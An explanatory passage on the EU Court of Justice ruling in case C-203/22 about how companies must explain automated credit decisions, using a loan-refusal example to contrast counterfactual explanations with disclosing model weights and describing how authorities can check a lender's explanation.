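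The EU Court of Justice ruled on the case, C-203/22, in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The court suggested that a company could instead tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

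In the loan example, a bank that lends only to applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying could easily explain its refusal to the 30-year-old. It could tell her that it estimated her chance at 71%, and that without the late payment the estimate would have been 87% and it would have accepted her. She could then check whether she really paid late. Even a complete and correct set of a neural network's weights would not help her do this.

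A lender with a black-box model can produce the same kind of sentence by rerunning the model with one fact changed. But the sentence is true only for that change, and the lender may pick a convenient fact and leave out a more embarrassing one. An outsider needs access to the model to check for this.

The ruling allows such a check even if the company claims that the algorithm is a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must then give the disputed information to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. With the algorithm and CK's data, an expert working for the authority could repeat the assessment and find out whether the company's explanation is correct.
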